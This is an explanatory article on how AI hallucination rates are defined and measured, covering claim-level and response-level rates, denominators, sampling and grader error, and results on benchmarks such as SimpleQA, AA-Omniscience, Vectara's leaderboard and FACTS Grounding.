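# Measuring AI hallucination rates before release, and checking high-stakes outputs with a second model

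## What a hallucination is and how its rate is calculated

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Much of this text is accurate, but some is false and written in the same fluent, confident prose as the rest. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations. Developers try to measure how often a model hallucinates before they release it, and some people who rely on models for legal, medical or scientific work have a second model check the first one's output. Both practices need a hallucination rate, and the same set of answers can have a rate of 2% or 18%, depending on what the evaluator counts.

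The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the word "confabulation" to "hallucination". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in its volume on generative AI, describes confabulation as a natural result of how these models work. They approximate the statistical patterns of their training data, and a statistically likely sentence can be false. NIST gives the example of a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

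### False statements and unsupported statements

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as true but that is either false or unsupported by the source the model was told to use. A checker needs facts about the world to identify a false statement, but only the source to identify an unsupported one.

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, describes hallucination in both closed-book and grounded tasks as content that lacks support under the task's stated frame of reference. In a closed-book task, the model answers from memory, without documents or search, and the frame of reference is the world. In a grounded task, the model must keep to documents that a user supplies or a search retrieves, and those documents are the frame of reference.

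Suppose a tenant gives a model a lease and asks how much notice the landlord must give. The lease does not mention notice, but the model answers "30 days", which happens to be the legal minimum where the tenant lives. The answer is true but still a hallucination, because nothing in the lease supports it. Conversely, a model that accurately summarises a newspaper article containing a wrong date will repeat the error. A grader (the person or model that labels outputs as right or wrong) will pass the summary if they only compare it with the article, but not if they look up the date.

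Older work instead distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source does not contain. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each. If a document places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the summary puts it in Rome, the error is intrinsic. If the document is about Paris and the summary adds that the city has Europe's largest rainforest, the error is extrinsic.

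The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" do not line up neatly with the split between false and unsupported claims. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that a factual error can be either, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the overlap as a sign that the field is still working out its categories. The choice of definition affects the reported rates, since it shapes what a benchmark measures, according to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). That paper also describes a proposal to limit "hallucination" to mismatches with the evidence the model should have used and to treat factual error as a separate subject. NIST uses a broader definition that also includes contradictions between two things the model wrote in the same context.

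Some claims fit neither label. If a grader searches the open web and finds no support for a claim, it may still be true, so Yu and colleagues keep a third label, "unknown", and warn against treating it as a favourable verdict. If the answer must rest on a supplied document, however, a claim the document doesn't support counts as a hallucination. Yu and colleagues also distinguish hallucination from deception, which requires evidence of goal-directed concealment or strategic misrepresentation. A false sentence alone is not evidence of either, so motive can't be inferred from a hallucination rate.

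### Units, denominators and prompts

The statement that a model "hallucinates 2% of the time" means nothing until someone adds the unit, the denominator, the prompts and the grader.

The unit makes the largest difference. A claim-level rate is the share of individual factual claims that are wrong or unsupported. A response-level rate is the share of whole responses that contain at least one such claim. If a fraction $c$ of claims is wrong, each response holds $k$ claims, and errors strike independently, then the response-level rate is

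$$1-(1-c)^k.$$

If 2% of claims are wrong and each response contains ten claims, the chance that a response has no errors is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of responses contain at least one error. With thirty claims per response, about 45% do. A model that starts to write longer answers will therefore have a higher response-level error rate even if each claim is as reliable as before.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a model that confuses two people with the same name at the start of a biography will probably get many of the later claims wrong too. In a set of 1,000 responses with ten claims each, 200 wrong claims give a claim-level rate of 2%. The share of responses containing an error is 20% if every wrong claim is in a different response, but 2% if the wrong claims completely fill twenty responses. Nobody can convert one rate into the other without knowing how the errors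 cluster, but an evaluator who has counted claims can easily publish both.

Counting claims also requires deciding where one claim ends and the next begins. "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1912" has one wrong date (the second prize came in 1911). A grader who treats the sentence as one claim records one error out of one, while a grader who splits it by prize records one out of two. Evaluators increasingly use software to split the claims. In slides from April, NIST (2026) described "measurement probes" that isolate every claim an AI system makes and use a language model to check it against the cited source.

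The hallucination rate also depends on the denominator. If a grader examines 100 claims, confirms 90, refutes 2 and cannot resolve 8, the rate is 2% of all claims, 2.2% of the claims with a verdict, or 10% of all claims if unresolved claims also count as failures. All three figures are defensible, and which one is useful depends on how much harm an unconfirmed claim would do to the reader. Abstentions, where the model says it does not know or declines to answer, also complicate the choice of denominator because they can lower the rate without making any answer more accurate.

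A measured hallucination rate depends on the prompts as well as the model, because some questions are harder than others. A developer who builds a test from questions that earlier models got wrong will measure a higher rate than one who samples the questions users actually ask. The harder test may be better for comparing models, while the sample of user questions may be better for predicting the rate users will see.

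### The hallucination profile

A single overall rate also hides variation between uses. Suppose a model makes errors in 1% of its answers from supplied documents and 10% of its answers from memory. Its overall rate would be 1.9% on a test where nine in ten questions come with documents, and 5.5% on a test where half do.

A hallucination profile avoids this by listing a model's rates context by context. It should vary at least these conditions:

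- Subject. Common facts, case law and drug interactions are different tests of memory.
- Access to sources or search. Access changes what the model can look up and also what counts as an error, since the frame of reference moves from the world to the documents.
- Length of input. A model may handle a two-page memo well and still misreport a two-hundred-page file.
- Number of turns. In a long conversation an early mistake can become the premise of later answers.
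- Language. A rate measured in English is evidence about English.
- Reasoning effort, meaning how much computation the model spends on intermediate steps before it answers.

The effect of reasoning effort is hard to predict. Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources on whether better reasoning makes models less factually reliable and found no comparison that established such a trade-off under matched conditions. They also cite evidence that letting the same model reason for longer can improve its recall of facts. Most comparisons of "reasoning" models with ordinary ones change the training data, rewards and method at once, so they cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. To learn how the effort setting affects a particular product, a tester has to run the same questions at each setting.

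Published benchmarks rarely supply a full profile. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, complain that benchmarks often cover a single task, such as question answering, summarisation or dialogue. Part of the reason is surely the number of responses required. Six conditions with only two settings each make 64 combinations, so at 300 responses per combination, a full profile takes 19,200 responses. In practice, a tester has to choose the combinations that resemble the planned use and state which ones were left out.

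### Sampling error

If a model's true error rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent trials is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A tester who sees no errors in 300 trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 1%. In general, $n$ error-free trials put the upper limit at roughly $3/n$, so showing that a rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 error-free trials.

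Even when a test finds errors, the measured rate is imprecise. Twenty errors in 1,000 trials give a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3% to 3.1%. Comparing models takes a larger test. If two models have true error rates of 2% and 3%, a test needs roughly 3,800 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

These calculations assume independent trials. Claims from the same response are not independent trials because errors cluster within a response, so 1,000 claims from 100 responses give less information about the hallucination rate than 1,000 claims from 1,000 responses.

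They also assume that the test questions are a random sample of the questions that matter. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released in February 2026, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often treat as one: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has the wider confidence interval because the test could have included other questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A release decision nearly always concerns generalized accuracy, since users will ask questions that aren't in the test.

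Repeating a question does not replace asking new ones. NIST analysed results from 22 models with a statistical method that separates variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. The models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems. On problems about simple tables, their results were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. The reverse was true for problems about formal logic. Asking thirty questions ten times each would therefore give a much better estimate of performance on the logic problems than on the table problems, even though each set would get 300 trials.

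### Grader error

This section has so far assumed a perfect grader, but real graders make mistakes. When hallucinations are rare, those mistakes can outnumber the hallucinations.

Three numbers describe a grader's performance. Sensitivity is the share of real hallucinations that it flags. Specificity is the share of sound claims that it passes. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Take a model with a true claim-level rate of 2% and a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, which sounds like a good grader. Out of 10,000 claims:

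| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Sound claims | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

The measured rate is 4.7%, more than twice the true rate. Only 180 of the 474 flags are correct, a precision of 38%. Sound claims outnumber hallucinations by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging 3% of the sound claims produces more flags than correctly flagging 90% of the hallucinations. If the true rate were 20%, the same grader would have a precision of 88%.

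This problem gets worse as models hallucinate less. If a developer cuts the true rate fourfold, from 2% to 0.5%, this grader's measured rate falls only from 4.7% to 3.4%, and 87% of its flags are false.

An evaluator who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can undo the distortion. Write $h$ for the true rate and $m$ for the measured rate. Flags come from hallucinations that the grader catches and from sound claims that it wrongly flags:

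$$m = \text{sensitivity}\times h + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-h).$$

Solving for $h$ gives

$$h = \frac{m + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

In the example, the formula gives $(0.0474 + 0.97 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.97 - 1) = 0.0174/0.87 = 0.02$, the true rate. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language-model graders. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to correct accuracy scores. That paper's "positive" class is the correct answer, so anyone applying its figures to hallucination flags has to swap sensitivity and specificity.

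The evaluator can only estimate the two inputs from a calibration set, a sample of claims that people have labelled by hand. At low hallucination rates, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the evaluator in the example estimated the specificity at 98% instead of 97%, the corrected rate would be 3.1%. At 96% it would be 0.9%, and at 95% it would fall below zero, a sign that the calibration set was too small.

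Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes both this second source of uncertainty and ordinary sampling error. If people have labelled 500 sound claims and 500 hallucinations, their variance formula gives a corrected rate in the example of 2% plus or minus about 1.7 points, even with an unlimited number of test claims. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 500 sound claims, so when hallucinations are rare, most of the labelled claims should be sound ones. The method also assumes that the human labels are correct, but people make mistakes too.

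Lee and colleagues show that an evaluator can calibrate a grader once and reuse the correction on a different mix of test items, as long as the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when those mistakes also depend on which model wrote the answer. He measured the denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, this value was 0.38 for one grader on answers from the model Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In the worse affected of the two subjects he examined, reusing one model's calibration for the other produced corrected figures that seemed to show clearly that the less accurate model was the more accurate one.

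Those are weak graders judging small models, and a grader like the one in the table would amplify such mismatches far less. But Fiedler's objection applies directly to a hallucination profile, where the evaluator deliberately varies the subject, language and length of the input. Agreement between graders and people varies between tests, and a specificity measured on short English answers may not hold for long medical files. It is safer to label some claims in every context the profile covers.

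Some detectors give each claim a score instead of a yes-or-no label. Researchers often summarise these scores with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound claim. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

### Official requirements to test accuracy

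In the United States, federal guidance on these tests is voluntary. In July 2024, NIST published its generative AI profile, a companion guide to the agency's general risk framework. The profile recommends that organisations measure performance in conditions similar to deployment, verify the sources and citations in a system's outputs before release, and avoid extrapolating from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". The general framework is under revision, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

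More detailed guidance is appearing in drafts. NIST opened *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft on running and reporting benchmarks, to comment until 31 March 2026. It also opened *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for building tests around an organisation's own goals, to comment until 6 October. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of measurement bodies, issued a best-practice document on automated evaluations in July, but the document does not cover how to interpret the results.

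Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a binding rule that does not apply yet, requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics behind them, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* page. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) changed the timetable. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law. Article 15 does not cover chatbots outside those categories. For the systems it does cover, it sets no maximum error rate and does not specify whether a provider should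 count claims or responses.

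## Short factual questions answered from memory

The simplest hallucination tests give a model short questions with one correct answer each, and no access to documents or search. Each response contains a single claim, so the claim-level and response-level rates are the same. The rate still depends on the denominator, which differs among the best-known tests of this kind.

### How the tests work

In 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues describe in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. The benchmark has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Human trainers wrote questions whose answers would not change over time, and most had to be ones that an OpenAI model of the time answered incorrectly. A second trainer answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept only those on which the two agreed. After a third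 trainer answered a sample of 1,000, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the dataset was still faulty. A language model compares each response with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Errors in 3% of the questions matter little when models answer half the questions wrong, but they matter more as models improve. To address this, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google removed near-duplicates, corrected or dropped questions whose sources conflicted, rebalanced the topics and revised the grader's instructions. The resulting benchmark, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), has 1,000 questions.

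Both versions summarise performance with an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If $c$ is the first share and $a$ is the share of questions attempted, the F-score is $2c/(1+a)$. One more guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 0.56 therefore gains on average from any guess that is more than 28% likely to be right.

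Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience benchmark subtracts points for wrong answers. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. A language model generated them from academic and industry sources, according to the company's *AA-Omniscience* page. In October 2026 the company replaced it with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version drops questions that had become too easy, fixes ambiguous ones and adds new ones, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. The grader labels each response correct, incorrect, partial answer or not attempted. The headline score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so a model that always abstains gets 0.

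Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 10, its hallucination rate is 30/40, or 75%. Dividing by all 100 questions would give 30%.

The share of all questions answered wrongly is the chance that someone who asks such a question gets a false answer. Artificial Analysis' rate is roughly the chance that a model without the right answer gives a wrong one instead of admitting it doesn't know. This second rate can rise when a model improves. If the model in the example learned the answers to five of the ten questions it had abstained on, its rate would rise from 75% to 86% (30/35), even though it would give no new false answers.

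### The GPT-5 results on SimpleQA

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model, gives accuracy and "hallucination rate" on SimpleQA for seven models without web access. The card does not specify whether the hallucination rate is a share of all questions or only of those answered. But the two figures add up to 100% of questions when combined with the abstention rates in OpenAI's article on hallucinations the following month, which are 52% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 1% for the older o4-mini. In the table below, the first two columns of figures come from the card and the rest are calculated from them.

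| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as share of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, as share of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% | 42% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 35% | 74% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 87% | 51% |
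| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 93% | 54% |

The two small models, gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini, answer about the same share of questions correctly, but o4-mini gives nearly three times as many wrong answers because it almost never abstains. A leaderboard that showed only accuracy would rank o4-mini slightly higher.

Switching to Artificial Analysis' denominator keeps gpt-5-thinking-mini, gpt-5-thinking and o4-mini in the same order but changes the distances between them. With all questions as the denominator, gpt-5-thinking's rate (40%) is much closer to gpt-5-thinking-mini's (26%) than to o4-mini's (75%). With Artificial Analysis' denominator, its rate is 89%, close to o4-mini's 99%. It answers far more questions correctly than o4-mini, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it nearly always gives a wrong answer rather than abstaining.

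The ranking of the seven models by error rate changes with the denominator. The older o3 has a lower error rate than GPT-4o as a share of all questions (46% against 52%), but a higher one as a share of questions not answered correctly (100% against 93%). gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main also swap places, but the difference is too small to trust because the published figures are rounded.

The last column gives a third ranking, the one that matters to someone who already has an answer. On this measure, gpt-5-thinking is the best of the seven models. More than half of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini gives are wrong, which puts it level with GPT-4o, even though it had the lowest rate on both other measures.

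### Does scoring teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess partly because most tests reward it. They also trace some errors to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that would let a model work them out. They prove a lower bound on errors for such facts: if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

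The second part covers why later training doesn't remove these errors. Developers tune and select models using benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for abstaining. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits uncertainty.

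A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p-\lambda(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. This threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the threshold $t$ in the question's instructions and set the penalty at $t/(1-t)$. They want the mainstream tests of mathematics, science and coding to do this, because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

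The size of the penalty can decide which model ranks higher. Applied to the SimpleQA figures, a penalty of 1 gives gpt-5-thinking 0.15 points per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini −0.04. With a penalty of 3, they get −0.65 and −0.56, so the smaller model ranks higher. The order changes at a penalty of about 2.4, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 70%. With a penalty of 3, a model that abstained on every question would beat all seven. These scores are a little unfair because nobody told the models about a penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold.

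Critics of the proposal have pointed to its commercial cost. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that users would abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to, say, 30% of their questions, and that estimating confidence properly takes extra computation. He accepted that the economics differ where mistakes are expensive. An adjustable confidence threshold partly addresses this objection, since a trivia app could set it at 30% and a hospital at 95%, but it gives developers no reason to choose the higher setting for a mass-market product.

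A penalty for wrong answers also only helps if the model can tell its good guesses from its bad ones. Kalai and colleagues reply that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. For example, a model that knows no Māori can decline a question about Māori without learning the language. The results for gpt-5-thinking-mini partly support this argument. It gives 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than o4-mini and only 2 fewer correct ones, so it seems to abstain mostly on questions it would have got wrong. But it still gets 54% of its attempts wrong, so it is still poor at judging what it knows.

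It is harder to assess how much ordinary scoring causes models to guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that such scoring favours guessing, but they do not train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules to compare how often they guess. AA-Omniscience has penalised wrong answers since its launch in November 2025, yet ten months later a leading OpenAI model still had a hallucination rate of 92% on it. This fits their view that one such test is not enough.

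Even Artificial Analysis gives hallucination less weight than knowledge, assigning 10% of its overall Intelligence Index to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. The second component also inherits the flaw in the hallucination rate's denominator. A model that gets 79% of questions right and 12% wrong, and abstains on 9%, would lower its index score by learning the answers to a ninth of the questions it abstains on. It would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.14 for hallucination.

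### The latest AA-Omniscience results

When the AA-Omniscience benchmark launched, only three models gave more correct answers than wrong ones. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) report that Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%, respectively. This means they answered 39% and 49% of all questions incorrectly. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score (correct minus wrong answers), which Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed to its low hallucination rate.

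Scores have risen considerably since then. On version 1.1, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79% at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis. The difference between those figures implies that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, or about 57% of the questions it fails to answer correctly. "Wrong 12% of the time" and "a 57% hallucination rate" are both accurate, but they would give readers very different impressions.

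Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1, at 4% each. They give wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions, a third of Fable 5.2's share. They also answer fewer questions than Fable 5.2, perhaps because they have less factual knowledge. No model outside the Fable 5.2 family has a net score above 64, so neither Gemini model can be more than about 66% accurate. Users may prefer Fable 5.2 if they can easily check answers and Gemini if they can't.

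A low hallucination rate is not impressive by itself, because a model can achieve one by abstaining on nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third with a rate of 8%. On the original version, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

For OpenAI's GPT-6 family, the clearest published comparison is on the original version. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The 92% means that Sol gave a wrong answer to 92% of the questions it did not get right, not that 92% of its answers were false. Because accuracy rose, the share of all questions answered wrongly must also have fallen, by at least 44%.

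OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement also reports a drop from 12.2% to 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark". That benchmark appears to measure false claims the model makes about its own capabilities, so the drop neither confirms nor contradicts the AA-Omniscience result.

Anthropic's models moved the other way over the summer. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 72.6% for Fable 5.1, again on the original version. Accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%, so the nine-point rise in the hallucination rate meant less than two more wrong answers per hundred questions (about 24, up from about 22). The two models' net scores were level.

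Small changes in method can shift a measured hallucination rate as much as a new model can. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a rate of 55% for Fable 5 at its launch, nearly nine points below the September figure. Artificial Analysis replaced the grader in between, which may explain the difference, although the company does not say so. Artificial Analysis (2026) described the effect of the August grading changes as small, with most models moving by less than a point on the Intelligence Index. But the hallucination rate counted for only 4% of that index at the time, so a nine-point change in the rate would have moved the index by less than half a point.

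Sampling error affects the hallucination rate more than the accuracy. With 3,000 questions, Fable 5.2's accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 1.5 points. Its hallucination rate is calculated only from the 630 or so questions it did not answer correctly, so its interval is about plus or minus 4 points. As models answer more questions correctly, that group shrinks and the rate becomes noisier.

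Leaked questions seem to be a smaller worry for now. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. When version 1.1 launched, the average net scores across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the two sets.

### What the results predict about ordinary use

Both tests are deliberately hard, since SimpleQA favoured questions that earlier models got wrong and Artificial Analysis removed questions that current models answer easily. The absolute rates they report are therefore probably higher than those in everyday use. The tests are better evidence of how a model behaves at the limits of its knowledge.

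Short factual questions can also miss large improvements. Between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, the error rate on SimpleQA fell only from 46% to 40%. On prompts that ask for long factual answers, such as biographies, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3 with browsing on or off, so search can't account for the whole difference. The improvement is probably larger on these prompts because a model writing a biography can leave out a date it is unsure of, whereas a SimpleQA question asks for exactly that date. OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT-like conversations, covered later, also show a much larger improvement than SimpleQA does.

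Results also vary by subject. When AA-Omniscience launched, the leading models in its six domains came from three laboratories, so a good overall score is weak evidence that a model is reliable on a particular subject, such as tax law. Each question is separate, so the results don't show how models perform in long conversations.

Turning search on changes the task, because the model can look answers up instead of recalling them. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search answered 90% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with the 44% that the GPT-5 card gives for GPT-4o without search. That is close to a best case for search, because SimpleQA's answers came from web pages. Search would help much less with a question about a company's unpublished accounts, or one on which websites disagree.

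ChatGPT has browsing on by default, but many developers who build on OpenAI's models do not use it, so the closed-book rate still matters for their products. It also matters when search is optional, because an overconfident model may answer from memory instead of searching. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge but low hallucination rates may suit systems that can pass questions to outside tools. A closed-book test does not measure the errors a model can make when it searches, such as picking a bad page or misreporting a good one.

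## Answers and summaries based on supplied documents

A model can find the right document and still misreport it. Grounded tests measure how often this happens. The tester gives the model a document and tells it to use nothing else, and a grader checks each statement in the response against that document. Some verifiers, covered later, search for outside evidence instead. The first two tests described below judge the response as a whole, so a single unsupported phrase can make it fail.

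A grounded test also needs a rule for scoring refusals. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tests hallucination detectors on Korean financial conversations, counts it as an error to answer when the documents don't contain the answer or to refuse when they do. Every model tested as a detector did worst at judging refusals.

### Vectara's summarisation leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software, ranks models by how often their summaries include claims the source doesn't support. In late 2025 it replaced the original 1,000 articles that models had to summarize with over 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). About half are simple, such as a personal essay on panic attacks, and the rest are complex, such as a technical manual on how an electronic device starts up. The articles cover ten subjects, including law,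 medicine and finance, and Vectara keeps them private.

The prompt contains instructions to summarise using only the passage, infer nothing, and stay under 20% of the original length, along with a sentence for the model to use if it can't summarise the text. An automatic judge, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then scores each summary from 0 to 1. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinations, and the published rate is their share of all completed summaries.

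When the new version launched, around the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. The launch figures don't cover the newest models. DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a third-party summary, gives May 2026 as the date of the latest update.

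Vectara made its test harder because the best models had bunched together at the top of the old leaderboard, and it reports much higher hallucination rates on the new one. The increase doesn't mean that models got worse. It also doesn't measure how much harder the new articles are, because Vectara changed the prompt too. The judge seems to have changed as well, since Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used HHEM-2.1 in August 2025 and DEV.co lists HHEM-2.3.

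The larger set makes the rates more precise. At a rate of 3.3%, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 0.4 points with 7,700 articles and 1.1 points with 1,000. The gap between Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro is therefore far too large to be sampling error, but it could have other causes.

One possible reason for the gap is summary length, because these rates count summaries with errors, not individual false claims. If errors were independent and Gemini 3 Pro had the same error rate per claim as Flash-Lite, it would reach 13.6% by making about 4.4 times as many claims per summary. Length seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, but a smaller difference could explain some of it. The leaderboard lists each model's average summary length, which is worth checking before comparing two rates.

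Refusals can also make a model look more accurate than it is, because the hallucination rate excludes them. The chart of the top 25 models includes only those that summarised at least 95% of the articles. A model that summarised exactly 95% with a 3% hallucination rate would have a rate of about 8% if it had attempted the rest and got them all wrong.

The judge's own mistakes are harder to assess. It flagged 3.3% of Flash-Lite's summaries, so at most 3.3% of those summaries were flagged wrongly. If it were equally prone to false alarms on Gemini 3 Pro's summaries, roughly 10% of those would contain real errors. But a judge can be harsher on one model's style than another's, as Fiedler found with other graders. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that popular detectors could still improve considerably on answers drawn from retrieved documents, and that asking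 a general-purpose language model to judge works about as well as specialised methods.

### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark covers more kinds of writing. Each of its 1,719 examples pairs a request written by a person with a real document of up to 32,000 tokens (Google DeepMind, 2024). In one example, the model is given a text on how US courts have treated federal prosecutions over medical marijuana and must say what the First Circuit concluded. In others, it must write a summary or a rewrite.

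*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which keeps the same prompts but uses new judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each decide whether the document supports every claim that needs support. They also check whether the response properly addresses the request, because a model could otherwise score well with a vague answer, such as saying that a company "faced challenges". A response that fails either check counts as inaccurate, and the final score averages the two judges' scores.

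In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). The differences between second, third and fourth place are within the margin of error. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%, and OpenAI's older o3 and o4-mini scored lowest with 36.2% and 29.3%.

It would be wrong to conclude that a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses contain unsupported claims. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses. Their precision and recall figures imply the following counts:

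| Judge | Unsupported responses caught (of 68) | Supported responses wrongly flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |

On average, the two judges catch 58% of unsupported responses and wrongly flag 22% of supported ones. If those rates held across the benchmark, a model whose responses were always supported by its documents would score only about 78%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's score may be close to the highest these judges would give any model.

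Applying the correction formula from the first section to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25.8% failure rate gives an estimated true rate of about 10%, but the human-rated sample is so small that this estimate could be off by more than ten points either way. For o3, the same formula gives an impossible 116%. Either the judges make different mistakes on o3's responses, or many of those responses failed because they didn't address the request. The scores are therefore better evidence of large differences between models than of how often any model hallucinates.

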